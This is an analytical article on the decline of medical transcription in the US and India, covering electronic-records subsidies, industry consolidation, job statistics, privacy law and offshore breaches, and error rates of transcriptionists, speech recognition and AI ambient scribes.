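The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act became law in February 2009 as part of that year's economic stimulus. It had Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, offer each eligible doctor up to $44,000 over five years for using electronic records. Hospitals could receive millions of dollars. From 2015, Medicare cut payments to doctors who did not use electronic records. The act also made transcription companies directly liable for breaches of patient privacy.

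To earn the money, doctors and hospitals had to show "meaningful use" of the software, which included reporting on government-defined quality measures. A computer can easily count how many patients smoke if each record has a box for smoking, but if the fact is somewhere in a dictated paragraph, a person has to find it. MedQuist said that extracting such information by hand could take 40 minutes per record. The payments therefore rewarded doctors for entering information into fields, and MIT Technology Review reported that they could not do this by dictation.

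Electronic records also put pressure on budgets. Clay (2019), in *Transcription Trends*, cites a health system in Buffalo, New York, that was spending more than $100 million on a new record system. She wrote that hospitals with such bills looked for savings and asked doctors to document their own work. The hospitals then moved their transcriptionists to other jobs or gave the remaining dictation to a contractor at a lower line rate. Clay ran transcription operations at iMedX, so she saw negotiations over such contracts from the contractor's side.

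Few people in the industry expected this. American Medical News (2009) reported a survey by KLAS, a healthcare technology research firm, in which 44 percent of institutions expected to dictate more, partly because doctors would have to document more. Transcend Services, the second-largest American transcription company, told investors in its annual report for 2010 that doctors might start dictating progress notes they had previously written by hand, though it acknowledged that some sellers of electronic records wanted to replace transcription with templates. Nuance, which made the most widely used medical dictation software, was developing a system that would extract facts from dictation and fill in the fields automatically. If the system had worked well enough and soon enough, doctors could have kept dictating and still collected the payments.

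Dictation survived electronic records in some places. The two health systems in the study by Zhou and colleagues both used the Epic record system, and in 2016 both still had transcriptionists correcting software drafts. *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents* (Zhou, 2019) reports that front-end speech recognition had become the main kind at both by the end of a four-year project that began in 2015. Electronic records gave doctors a place to enter text on screen, and better software made it bearable to do so. At these two health systems, neither the records nor the software would have removed the transcriptionist as easily alone.

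### Falling prices and fewer companies

Offshore transcription was only slightly cheaper for customers, even though Indian transcriptionists earned roughly a tenth of American pay. In the KLAS survey, offshore companies charged an average of 13 cents a line and American companies 15, a difference of 13 percent. Supervision, profit and lower output per worker absorbed much of the savings on wages, and competition from offshore work had probably already lowered the American price.

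Prices kept falling. MedQuist's revenue fell 6 percent to $307.2 million in 2009, and AuntMinnie's *MedQuist revenues dip in 2009* attributed this to cheaper transcription and lower maintenance income. The company's transcription workforce also shrank, from about 6,000 in late 2007, according to AuntMinnie's *MedQuist announces job cuts*, to about 5,000 a year later. Even after it bought Spheris in 2010, it had only about 5,600 transcriptionists.

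Large companies had an advantage because they could spread the cost of software and privacy compliance over more lines of transcription. Sellers of speech recognition charged by volume. MedQuist paid Nuance a fee for every line that went through its software, and paid another supplier, Multimodal Technologies, a monthly fee for a set number of recorded minutes. With volume pricing, the software cost the same per line in Bangalore as in Tennessee, so low Indian wages delayed automation less than they would have if sellers had charged per user.

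The largest companies soon began buying one another. The prices of Nuance's first two purchases in the table come from AuntMinnie's *Nuance to buy Dictaphone* and *Nuance to acquire eScription*, and the price of its last comes from 451 Research's *Nuance consolidates with Transcend acquisition*. The price for Multimodal, which traded as M\*Modal, is the sum of the cash and shares listed in For The Record's *Industry News*.

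| Year | Buyer | Company bought | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Nuance | Dictaphone (dictation and speech recognition) | $357m |
| 2008 | Nuance | eScription (back-end speech recognition) | $363m |
| 2010 | CBay and MedQuist | Spheris (transcription, bankrupt) | $116m |
| 2010 | Transcend | Spryance, known as Heartland (transcription, mostly in India) | $6.5m |
| 2011 | MedQuist's parent | M\*Modal (speech recognition) | $130m |
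| 2012 | Nuance | Transcend (transcription) | about $300m |

By 2012 the largest transcription company owned one of its two software suppliers, and the other supplier owned the second-largest transcription company. Buyers valued software much more highly than typing. Nuance paid 8.1 times annual sales for eScription, a software company, but 2.4 times for Transcend, a transcription company, according to 451 Research. The merged MedQuist business, which had taken the name M\*Modal, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2014 with heavy debts from a buyout, so the bankruptcy reflected its borrowing as much as demand for transcription.

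Nuance's figures show its speech recognition software displacing its own transcription service. In the last quarter of 2015, customers were sending the service work at a rate of 5.14 billion lines a year. A year later the rate was 4.65 billion, a fall of 9.5 percent, according to Nuance's *2017 fourth quarter and fiscal year results* (2017). Revenue from Dragon Medical, its front-end speech recognition software, grew by 19 percent over the 2017 financial year. The line count then dropped to 2.94 billion in the summer of 2017, but that was because malware had shut down the transcription service.

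Nuance had spent about $1 billion in six years on dictation and transcription businesses. In November 2020 it announced that it would sell the part that employed transcriptionists to the investors Assured Healthcare Partners and Aeries Technology. Nuance (2020) said it wanted to concentrate on conversational AI and on software that listens to consultations. Sales of the cloud version of Dragon Medical had grown by 38 percent that year.

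### The American job count

The table compares two counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau's employer survey leaves out the self-employed, while its employment projections, which also supply the figures in its careers handbook, include them. The 2000 figure that includes the self-employed is cited in Kshetri and Dholakia, and the 2016 figure in Clay. The 1999 figure comes from Shniper, and the other employer figures come from the Bureau's survey for 2000, its *2001 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*.

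| Year | Jobs, including self-employed | Employees only |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | – | 97,260 |
| 2000 | 102,000 | 97,330 |
| 2001 | – | 94,090 |
| 2006 | 98,000 | – |
| 2010 | 95,100 | – |
| 2016 | 57,400 | – |
| 2023 | – | 52,420 |
| 2025 | 42,000 | – |
| 2035 | 40,200 (projected) | – |

The endpoints of 102,000 and 42,000 are reasonably comparable. Both come from the projections series, and the occupation has kept the same code. If the 2025 figure leaves out the self-employed, the right starting point would be 97,330, and employment would have fallen to 43 percent of its old level instead of 41. The definition has changed slightly, with "various electronic devices" replacing headsets and foot pedals, but both versions include people who edit reports, so the change shouldn't have removed editors from the count. Both figures count jobs, not hours, so they would not show a shift to part-time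 work.

Employment fell unevenly. It dropped by only 7 percent in the ten years to 2010, then by 40 percent in the next six years, and by another 27 percent in the nine years to 2025.

Most of the jobs lost after 2010 were in hospitals. According to the Bureau's 2012 handbook, hospitals employed 35 percent of transcriptionists in 2010, or about 33,000 people. By 2025 the share was 11 percent, or fewer than 5,000. Doctors' offices went from about 21,000 to 16,000 over the same period. Jobs at American contractors did not grow to offset these losses. Business support services had about 14,000 transcriptionists in 2010, and a broader category that also includes temporary staffing firms had fewer than 13,000 in 2025. The work must have gone to software, to doctors or abroad.

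Doctors' offices may have kept more of their transcriptionists because the job there is broader. The Bureau says it may also include answering the telephone and greeting patients. That fits the argument that narrow jobs are easier to automate, though small practices may just have been slower to change.

The Bureau's forecasts have been much too high. In a handbook entry based on 2006 figures, it expected 112,000 transcriptionists by 2016, almost twice the actual number. It said offshoring and speech recognition would not significantly reduce the need for them, partly because American transcriptionists usually had to edit the reports that came back from abroad. In the 2012 handbook, it predicted 100,700 jobs by 2020. It now expects the number of jobs to fall by 4 percent, or about 1,900, between 2025 and 2035. But its 2025 figure is about 10,000 lower than the 2023 figure from the employer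 survey, which didn't include the self-employed. The two series may not match exactly, but a loss of only 1,900 jobs over ten years still looks optimistic.

### How much each cause explains

The number of American jobs depends on five things:

American jobs = reports × share dictated × share of dictation handled by transcriptionists × share kept onshore ÷ reports per worker

Suppose reports per worker rose by half. If nothing else had changed, employment would have fallen to 67 percent of its old level (1 ÷ 1.5). It actually fell to 41 percent, so the product of the other four terms must have fallen to about 62 percent of its old level (0.62 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.41).

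The number of lost jobs attributable to productivity depends on the order of the calculation. Starting from 102,000 jobs, a 50% gain in productivity removes 34,000. If the other causes are applied first, they cut employment to 63,000, and the same gain then removes only 21,000. Assuming a 50% gain, faster work therefore explains between about a third and a little over half of the 60,000 lost jobs.

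Some of the terms are easier to measure than others. Transcription companies log every line, so they know their output per worker, though few have published it. Hospitals count admissions and visits, which give a rough idea of the number of reports. A few large companies told investors how much work they sent abroad. But nobody seems to have counted what share of American medical notes began as dictation, or what share of that dictation reached a transcriptionist.

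The next table shows how those two missing shares must have changed if the number of reports grew by 20 percent, roughly in line with the American population. The offshore share of output starts at 2 percent in 2000, because India had about 6,100 transcriptionists in 1999 and each produced perhaps a third as much as an American. The last column combines the two missing shares into the proportion of all reports that transcriptionists handled, and compares 2025 with 2000.

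| Reports per worker | Offshore share in 2025 | Proportion of reports that transcriptionists handled, 2025 as a percentage of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20% | 42% |
| Up by half | 20% | 63% |
| Doubled | 20% | 84% |
| Up by half | 50% | 101% |

An offshore share of 20 percent is a guess based on figures for the years around 2011. Transcend estimated that hospitals contracted out about half of their transcription, and the biggest contractors sent between a third and a half of their work abroad. That puts the offshore share at 17 to 24 percent of all transcription, though it was probably lower because small local companies sent less of their work abroad. The share in 2025 could be much higher.

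Doctors changed their habits. Nuance's line count fell by 9.5 percent in a year, and that count does not depend on where transcriptionists work or how fast they are. Some of the lines may have gone to competitors, but the growth of Dragon Medical and the switch at Zhou's two health systems suggest that many went to doctors. If half the work had gone abroad, as in the last row, doctors would not have needed to change their habits. So either less than half the work went abroad, or reports per worker rose by less than half.

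The timing also suggests that doctors' own documentation was important. The steepest fall, between 2010 and 2016, came as the HITECH payments began. For faster work alone to explain it, reports per worker would have needed to rise by 66 percent in six years. MedQuist was already using software for three-quarters of its volume by then, so it had little room for a gain of that size. Hospitals' own departments had more room, because many of them adopted back-end speech recognition later. Offshoring was also growing and may explain part of the fall.

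Software and offshoring probably offset the growth in medical care during the 2000s, which kept American transcription employment roughly level. After 2010 doctors also began to write more notes themselves, and employment collapsed. This partly supports the objection that transcription was a special case. Public money probably made the fall earlier and faster. But the subsidy doesn't explain all of it, because hospitals kept replacing transcriptionists after installing electronic records, as front-end speech recognition improved.

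### Why American losses say little about India

The same formula works for India if the share of work kept onshore is replaced with the share sent to India. That change can reverse the result, because moving a transcriptionist's work from an American hospital to Hyderabad lowers the American count and raises the Indian one.

The second row of the table shows how much employment in the two countries could diverge. American employment falls by 59 percent, while the offshore share of the work rises from 2 to 20 percent. The number of reports grows by a fifth, 37 percent less of the work reaches transcriptionists, and each person produces 50 percent more, so offshore employment ends up five times as high as in 2000. The real figure could be very different, and Indian employment could have peaked well before 2025 and then fallen sharply. We can't tell from the American count when any such fall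 happened or how many people it affected.

American and Indian transcriptionists also often worked for different kinds of employer. More than half of the American jobs lost after 2010 were in hospitals' own departments, where managers could move a transcriptionist to the front desk or the billing office. Indian transcriptionists worked for contractors and subcontractors, which could lose a customer's entire workload when a contract ended. But those contractors could also take over work that American hospitals no longer wanted to do themselves. In the year to early 2012, when American employment was already falling fast, M\*Modal's offshore output grew by about a fifth.

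## What privacy law did to offshore transcription

Software and electronic records reduced the amount of dictation that needed typing. Federal privacy law never required the remaining work to stay in the United States, which would have hurt the Indian trade further. It required hospitals to sign contracts with the companies that handled their recordings, and later made those companies answer directly to regulators. Much of the political pressure for stricter rules came from a 2003 dispute over unpaid work.

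### The threat from Karachi

On 7 October 2003, the UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco received an email from Lubna Baloch, a transcriptionist in Karachi, Pakistan. She wrote that a man named Tom Spires owed her money and had cut off contact. She threatened to post the hospital's patient records and its doctors' recordings online unless it found him and made him pay. She attached dictation by UCSF doctors, reportedly about two patients.

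UCSF hadn't known its dictation was going abroad. Lazarus (2003), in *A tough lesson on medical privacy*, a column for the San Francisco Chronicle, traced its route. For 20 years the hospital had sent some of its dictation to Transcription Stat, a company in nearby Sausalito. The owner, Kim Kaneko, divided hundreds of files a day among 15 subcontractors. One of them, Sonya Newburn in Florida, handled about 30 UCSF files a day and gave some to Spires, in Texas. Spires apparently passed work on to Baloch. Kaneko knew Newburn used subcontractors but assumed they did the work themselves. Newburn said she had told Spires not to send anything overseas. Lazarus could not reach Spires for comment.

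Newburn telephoned Baloch and agreed to pay her about $500, part of what Baloch said she was owed. The next day Baloch withdrew the threat and told UCSF she had destroyed the files, though the hospital had no evidence that she had. Her email had asked for money she said she had already earned, although Kshetri and Dholakia describe her threat as a demand for higher pay. Each extra subcontractor was another person who might not pay the next, so long chains created a security risk as well as a legal one.

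Later that month, workers in Bangalore made a similar threat against Heartland Information Services, an Ohio company that sent dictation from dozens of American hospitals to India. According to Creative Loafing Charlotte's *Outsourcing your privacy*, they demanded cash, and the Indian authorities eventually arrested them. California Healthline's *Indian Workers Threaten To Expose Confidential U.S. Medical Files* quotes a Heartland representative who dismissed them as "disgruntled employees" and said the case "shows that the system works". The company had an interest in saying so. It also employed these workers itself, so they must have been easier to find than a stranger four contracts away.

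### Who was responsible

The main American law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces. HIPAA's privacy rule applies only to "covered entities", which are health insurers, claims clearinghouses and most doctors and hospitals, according to HHS's *Business Associates*. A hospital that gave patient records to a transcription company had to sign a "business associate agreement" with it, setting out what the company could do with the records and how it had to protect them. The company had to get the same promises from its subcontractors.

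According to *Privacy* (2006), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, the hospital did not have to check that anyone kept these promises and had to act only if it learned of a pattern of serious violations. It therefore had little legal reason to ask who did its transcription.

HIPAA did not ban offshore transcription. In its current guidance, HHS says its rules contain no special requirements for records that contractors handle outside the United States. Hospitals must still consider the location when they assess risks, partly because privacy protections may be harder to enforce in another country.

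The HITECH Act of 2009 made contractors directly liable. HHS put this into effect in 2013 and extended it to subcontractors. Crowell & Moring's *Final HIPAA Rules Clarifies Direct Liability of Business Associates and Subcontractors* (2013) explains that both now faced enforcement for breaking the security rule and parts of the privacy rule. The table applies the old and new rules to the UCSF case, assuming that everyone had signed the required agreements and leaving out criminal charges for the threat itself.

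| Link in the chain | Who could act over privacy in 2003 | Who could act under the 2013 rules |
|---|---|---|
| UCSF, San Francisco | HHS | HHS |
| Transcription Stat, California | UCSF, for breach of contract | UCSF and HHS |
| Sonya Newburn, Florida | Transcription Stat, for breach of contract | Transcription Stat and HHS |
| Tom Spires, Texas | Newburn, for breach of contract | Newburn and HHS |
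| Lubna Baloch, Karachi | Spires, for breach of contract | Still only Spires, in practice |

The new rules made little difference to overseas contractors. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *Storing PHI outside the United States* (2020) notes that HIPAA does not directly regulate them, so an American customer has to rely on its contract with them. Local law offered little protection either. In 2006, GAO found that India had no law protecting personal data.

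Regulators could also use consumer protection law. From 2009 to 2012, GMR Transcription Services, an American company, sent all its medical recordings to Fedtrans, an Indian contractor that passed them to independent typists. Fedtrans stored the files unencrypted on a system that anyone could open without a password, and a search engine indexed thousands of transcripts. Some contained notes on psychiatric disorders, pregnancy loss and examinations of children. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursued GMR for failing to supervise its contractor. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, GMR had neither required Fedtrans to encrypt files nor asked to see its security policy or any audits. The settlement required GMR to have an outside expert assess its security every two years for 20 years.

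Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC’s 50th Data Security Settlement Sends a Message* (2014) concluded that the FTC expected closer supervision of contractors than HHS did, especially of those outside American jurisdiction. Under this approach, a company could no longer rely much on the defence that it didn't know who did the typing.

### Bills that failed and rules that passed

The UCSF case prompted attempts to restrict offshore work by law. *California could ban foreign outsourcing of patient files* (Chin, 2004) describes three such bills. State senator Joseph Dunn proposed a ban on sending medical information abroad, and conceded that it would raise labour costs for doctors and hospitals. Assemblyman Tim Leslie wanted to require contractors to tell their clients about offshore work, and doctors to get each patient's consent before any information left the country. Senator Liz Figueroa's bill,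 SB 1451, would have applied an existing California privacy law to anyone with access to the data, wherever they were (Mercury News, 2004).

Requiring consent could have been almost as restrictive as a ban. A doctor might dictate notes on 20 patients in a day. If two refused, the transcription company would have had to separate their recordings and keep American typists available to transcribe them.

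Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed Figueroa's bill. He called it "well intentioned" in his veto message but said that an ambiguity in it could conflict with the state's financial privacy law. In September 2004 he also vetoed a bill to stop state contractors from moving jobs abroad. *Schwarzenegger rejects bills to stem offshoring jobs* (Chorneau, 2004) reports that business leaders praised the decision and labour groups criticised it. In Congress, Representative Edward Markey introduced the *Safeguarding Americans From Exporting Identification Data Act* (2005), which would have required notice and consent before anyone sent personal information abroad, but it never became law.

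Lawmakers had poor figures to work with. In October 2003 Lazarus cited a trade estimate that about 10 percent of American transcription went abroad. Five months later the Chronicle put the share at "as much as half", according to California Healthline's *San Francisco Chronicle Examines Privacy Issues Related to Outsourced Medical Records* (2004). The trade cannot have grown that fast, and the higher figure may come from the common mistake of confusing outsourced work with offshore work.

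Some restrictions did apply in Medicaid, the state-run public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Offshore Outsourcing of Administrative Functions by State Medicaid Agencies* (2014) covers all 56 state and territorial agencies. Four prohibited offshore administrative work. Eleven had rules that allowed it, but Missouri and New Jersey allowed it only in limited circumstances. The other 41 had no rules and reported no offshore work. Seven agencies used offshore contractors or subcontractors, most often for computing, and none reported sending patient information abroad. The agencies may have underreported offshore work, because the inquiry began after one agency was found not to know that a contractor had sent claims overseas.

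Medicare required contractors to get written approval before performing certain computer functions offshore, such as looking up patients' data. But these Medicaid and Medicare rules covered the programmes' own administration, so they did not stop a private hospital from sending its dictation to Bangalore.

### How common offshore handling was

No official survey seems to have asked American hospitals how much dictation they sent abroad. The closest evidence is GAO's survey of organisations that administered Medicare, Medicaid and TRICARE, the military health programme, in 2005. Much of the offshore work they described was claims processing and data entry, so the results are only a rough guide to transcription.

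| Group | Replies | Knew that a main contractor sent patient data abroad | Did not know whether main contractors passed data on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Medicare plans | 173 | 19% | 57% |
| Contractors for traditional Medicare | 45 | 4% | 29% |
| State Medicaid agencies | 45 | 2% | 26% |
| TRICARE contractors | 8 | 0% | 20% |

Only two of the 271 respondents sent work directly to a foreign contractor. Most offshore handling was arranged by their contractors or subcontractors, which gave the respondents less control over it. The median private Medicare plan had 20 American contractors, but GAO asked about only the three largest, so the share of plans with work handled offshore was probably higher than reported. Of the 33 plans that knew of offshore handling, 25 named India as a destination.

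In 30 of those 33 cases, the American contractor sent the data to its own foreign office or an affiliated company, and in the other three it used an independent company abroad. Arrangements like UCSF's were therefore unusual among the cases that customers knew about, but they were also the kind customers were least likely to know about.

Privacy problems also had sources other than offshore work. In the same survey, 47 percent of private Medicare plans reported a recent privacy breach. Even if that included every plan that knew of offshore handling, 28 percent of all plans had a breach and no known offshore work.

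### Locked-down offices and larger companies

Some offshore companies had tightened their security before the UCSF case. Kshetri and Dholakia report that CBay was encrypting its internet traffic in 2000. By 2003 its centres used closed local networks and computers without disk drives, and only people who had signed confidentiality agreements could open a document. Other Indian outsourcing companies analysed logs of their employees' activity, and some let American clients monitor operations remotely. Customers' worries probably prompted these measures as much as HIPAA did.

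UCSF responded by changing its contracts to require advance notice of all subcontracting. Privacy experts told GAO that customers should assess a contractor's privacy practices before hiring it, monitor them afterwards and find out about any subcontractors. Only 27 percent of the private Medicare plans that outsourced such work did all three. One expert warned that contractors might resist asking for approval because they needed to respond quickly to changes in workload, which was one of the main reasons for using subcontractors in transcription.

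Precautions like these favour large companies. Suppose an annual audit and a part-time security manager cost $20,000 a year, an invented figure. A centre with 20 transcriptionists, each bringing in $11,000 a year, would spend 9 percent of its revenue on them. A company with 500 would spend less than 0.5 percent. A hospital would also find it easier to inspect one large centre than 25 small ones.

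How far this changed the industry is less certain. Large companies had most of India's transcription revenue by 2006, but they also had advantages in finding customers and buying software. Small companies did not disappear after the UCSF case. The estimated number of Indian transcription companies grew between 2002 and 2004, and Fedtrans was still sending GMR's recordings to independent typists in 2012.

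### Did regulation cause the decline?

Privacy rules do not appear to have caused the decline. Indian transcription's estimated revenue more than doubled between 2003 and 2006, despite HIPAA and the 2003 threats, and M\*Modal's offshore share was still rising in early 2012, three years after the HITECH Act. The rules may have slowed growth, but in 2009 offshore companies could pay for the precautions and still undercut American companies. The effect of the 2013 rules is harder to judge because no reliable count of Indian transcription covers the following years. By then American hospitals were already moving away from dictation, so even a sharp fall in Indian work would be weak evidence that the rules caused it.

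Customers' own restrictions may have kept more work out of India than any law did. Revenue Cycle Advisor says some healthcare organisations forbid contractors to store patient data outside the United States, although HIPAA doesn't require this. Michigan's contract went further and required all the typing to be done in the country. Nobody has counted such clauses, so their effect on jobs is unknown.

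UCSF remained willing to use Indian contractors. KQED's *UCSF losing some IT staff to outsourcing* reports that in 2016 UCSF was cutting 97 computing jobs, including 18 unfilled ones, and giving the work to HCL, a technology company based in India.

### When the contractor is an AI company

HIPAA applies to an AI supplier in much the same way as to a transcription company. HHS's *May a HIPAA covered entity or business associate use a cloud service* allows hospitals to process patient data on a supplier's servers if the supplier signs a business associate agreement. An AI company that turns a hospital's recordings into notes on its own servers is therefore directly liable under HIPAA, like a transcription company. The hospital doesn't need such an agreement if it runs the software entirely on its own machines and the supplier never handles the data.

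According to the law firm Hunton, the agreement must set out how the supplier may use the data and require the supplier to protect it. It should therefore settle whether the supplier can train its models on patients' recordings. But another law firm, ZwillGen, points out that HIPAA does not require suppliers to let customers audit them. A small clinic would probably find it hard to get a large AI company to agree to an audit.

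HIPAA generally does not cover health apps that patients choose for themselves. A Senate bill would extend protection to health information no matter who holds it, and a committee advanced the bill 22 to 0 in July 2026, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Data Privacy*. The bill would probably matter less for AI suppliers working for hospitals, since HIPAA already covers them.

Software removes the risk that an unpaid typist will threaten to publish a recording, but a badly configured computer system can still leak records, as happened at Fedtrans. A fault at one large AI supplier could expose records from many hospitals at once.

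A hospital's ban on sending records abroad can favour AI companies over offshore typists, although HIPAA itself does not favour software over people. An AI company with servers and staff in the United States can comply with the ban, as can an American typist, but a typist in Hyderabad cannot, however secure her office is.

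## Who corrected the errors, and how many remained

Whether a report was typed in the United States or India, someone had to find its mistakes before another clinician acted on it. Transcriptionists, reviewers and doctors used to share this work. With front-end speech recognition and ambient scribes, doctors do nearly all of it. They were always responsible for the signed note, but they used to receive a cleaner draft.

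### How reviewers scored a report

American reviewers weight errors by the harm they could do. AHDI's *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2025) deducts three points for a critical error, which is one that could hurt the patient, distort the bill, break privacy rules or matter in court. Examples include a wrong dose, the wrong side of the body or "hyper" for "hypo". A noncritical error, such as "gate" for "gait", damages the document without changing its medical meaning. Reviewers deduct at most half a point for minor slips in grammar or spelling.

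Reviewers turn these points into a score in one of two ways, and AHDI recommends a minimum of 98 for both. The first divides the points by the number of lines, like the method Kivi described.

Suppose a reviewer checks six reports of 50 lines each and finds one error, "mg" where the doctor said "mcg", which makes the written dose a thousand times too large. Under the first method, the score is 100 − 100 × 3 ÷ 300, or 99, so the transcriptionist passes. The second method scores each report separately, subtracting the error points from 100, so the report with the wrong dose scores 97 and fails. But AHDI also recommends averaging the scores of several reports, and the average for these six is 99.5.

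Companies' own scores could be too high. In For The Record, Kivi cited reported scores of 99.2 and 99.7, which no single report can get if the reviewer deducts whole points from 100. He said such companies' scores dropped dramatically when someone applied the trade standard.

The scores also come from small samples. In 2008, American reviewers customarily checked 3 percent of reports. A random sample of that size leaves out about 97 of every 100 dangerous errors. AHDI prefers that reviewers check reports before delivery, but accepts that deadlines often delay the check until after the doctor has signed. Sampling therefore helps managers see who needs training, but does little for patients whose reports weren't checked.

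Queries protect more patients, because a transcriptionist can raise one on any report. If she can't make out a word, she replays it at another speed, looks for it elsewhere in the report, consults reference works and the patient's chart, and asks a senior colleague. If that fails, she leaves a blank for the doctor to fill. AHDI calls guessing unethical and counts failure to flag a serious contradiction as a critical error. But a transcriptionist raises a query only when she has doubts, so she won't query a number she has confidently misheard.

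### What the transcriptionist and the doctor caught

The most detailed measurement of these checks is a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues in JAMA Network Open. It examined 217 notes (83 office notes, 75 discharge summaries and 59 operation reports) dictated by 144 doctors in at least 35 specialties. A pharmacy or medical student transcribed each recording as a reference, replaying it at different speeds and consulting the patient's record where the audio was unclear. The researchers then compared this reference with the software's draft, the transcriptionist's corrected version and the signed note.

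Each insertion, deletion or substitution counted as one error, and the error rate was the number of errors per 100 words of the reference transcript. An error was clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through billing or a lawsuit. Two doctors judged clinical significance independently and agreed in 86 percent of cases.

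| | Software draft | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Errors per note | 37.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Notes with any error | 96% | 58% | 42% |
| Share of errors that were clinically significant | 5.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Number of clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 64% | 15% | 8% |

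The transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91 percent, and the doctors then cut the remainder by about half. Clinically significant errors made up a larger share of the remaining errors after the transcriptionists' review (8.9 percent, up from 5.7) only because the transcriptionists removed an even higher proportion of the trivial ones. The doctors reduced the total number of remaining errors by just 29 percent, so they seem to have concentrated on the clinically significant ones.

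The signed notes were about 99.7 percent accurate by word count, but one in 13 still contained a clinically significant error. One doctor had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. Another signed note described a "grown mass" where the doctor had said "groin mass". Sixteen signed notes contained the marks that transcriptionists leave for unintelligible words, and in three the missing word was clinically significant. Some doctors evidently signed notes without reading them closely, and may not have read them at all.

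Without the transcriptionists, the doctors would have had to find 447 of the original 468 significant errors, or 96 percent, to leave only 21. They found about half of the 41 that reached them, though many errors in a raw draft are easier to see. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of breast imaging reports in which 23 percent of those made with speech recognition contained a major error, compared with 4 percent of those transcribed conventionally. They also cite an Australian study in which emergency doctors made 4.3 times as many errors with speech recognition as with a keyboard and mouse, and took 18 percent longer.

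The study covers one product at two health systems in 2016. The counts are probably a little low. When two people checked the same subset, each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found, though most of the missed errors were trivial. The software was also from an older generation that only turned speech into text. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns against applying evidence from such systems directly to newer products.

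### How eight units of insulin became 80

In December 2012 an Alabama jury awarded $140 million to the family of Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old woman with diabetes who died in 2008 after a tenfold overdose of insulin, according to Associated Press' *Alabama hospital pays damages for patient death* (2012). Her doctor at Thomas Hospital had dictated a dose of eight units. The hospital's American contractor, Precyse Solutions, passed the transcription to subcontractors, which Business Alabama's *Top Dollar Jury Awards* identifies as Medusind Solutions in Mumbai and Sam Tech Datasys in New Delhi. The summary came back with three critical errors, including a dose of 80 units.

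At least four people or groups could have stopped the error after that. The table combines Business Alabama's account with *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal*, a commentary for hospital risk managers by Rubin, Russell and Cohn (2013).

| Check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Quality review in Mumbai | Nobody followed the review procedure, according to the family's lawyer |
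| Doctor's review | The hospital used the summary before the doctor had checked or signed it |
| Hospital nurse | The original medication forms were away for scanning, so the nurse copied the dose from the unsigned summary onto an order form with the doctor's signature |
| Rehabilitation centre | Staff gave the 80 units without questioning the dose |

The order form was the most dangerous step because it made an unchecked draft look like a doctor's instruction. Rubin and colleagues add that quickly checking a reference work might have prompted a nurse to call the doctor or a pharmacist. A typist in India made the original mistake, but it reached the patient because American staff also skipped or missed checks.

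When the typing went abroad, some American transcriptionists became trainers and quality reviewers for the Indian staff. They soon complained to their supervisors about the errors, and one with more than 25 years' experience lost her job after complaining. Six former Precyse employees testified at the trial. According to Rubin and colleagues, the hospital saved two cents a line, or about a dollar on a typical report, by using the outside company.

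The verdict is well documented, but the amount the family received is not public. The hospital called the award excessive and planned to appeal. It later settled confidentially, as did Precyse and Medusind. Sam Tech did not contest the verdict. Much of the detail about the contractors comes from the family's lawyer, who had a reason to make them look bad.

### Whether offshore work was less accurate

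Witnesses at the trial also made claims about Indian quality in general, saying that the Indian companies' standards were between half and a twelfth as strict as American ones. Precyse's officials said the subcontractors followed American standards, but the subcontractors' own officials said they did not. This testimony concerns one chain of companies in a lawsuit, so it is weak evidence about the thousands of other people who typed American reports in India.

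AHDI says that outsourced reports often contain more blanks than reports from a hospital's own staff, but it gives no figures, and outsourced work includes work done by American companies as well as offshore ones. Its explanation, which is plausible for both, is that contractors' staff usually can't look up the patient's record or ask the doctor, and the recording may lose quality on its way to them. More blanks need not mean more errors, since a careful typist leaves a blank instead of guessing.

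The evidence on offshore quality includes no sound comparison, which would give the same recordings to Indian and American transcriptionists with similar experience and have reviewers score the results without knowing who typed them. Zhou and colleagues do not report where their transcriptionists worked. They did find 0.3 errors per 100 words after the transcriptionists' review at one health system and 0.7 at the other, though both used the same software. With that much variation between two American customers, comparing one Indian company with one American company would prove very little.

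### What ambient scribes leave out and make up

An ambient scribe can make mistakes that a typist rarely would. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* gives two examples from a Dutch-speaking clinic. The software turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. Nobody is likely to act on those errors. A third draft contained a more dangerous error because it read like a normal instruction. It advised the patient to continue chemotherapy, when the patient had only described past cancer treatment to a cardiologist.

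*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real consultations. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used an ambient scribe to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. In 5.3 percent of the rated drafts, they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left in the note, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. The doctors were volunteers in the pilot. They typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, so they may not have noticed when it omitted details they had also forgotten.

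Ontario's government tested AI scribes before letting doctors buy them through a provincial scheme. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that evaluators found inaccuracies in notes from most of the approved suppliers. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, more than half of the 20 suppliers' systems recorded incorrect medical information, including wrong medicines. The institute cautions that the test results apply to products in use up to the summer of 2025.

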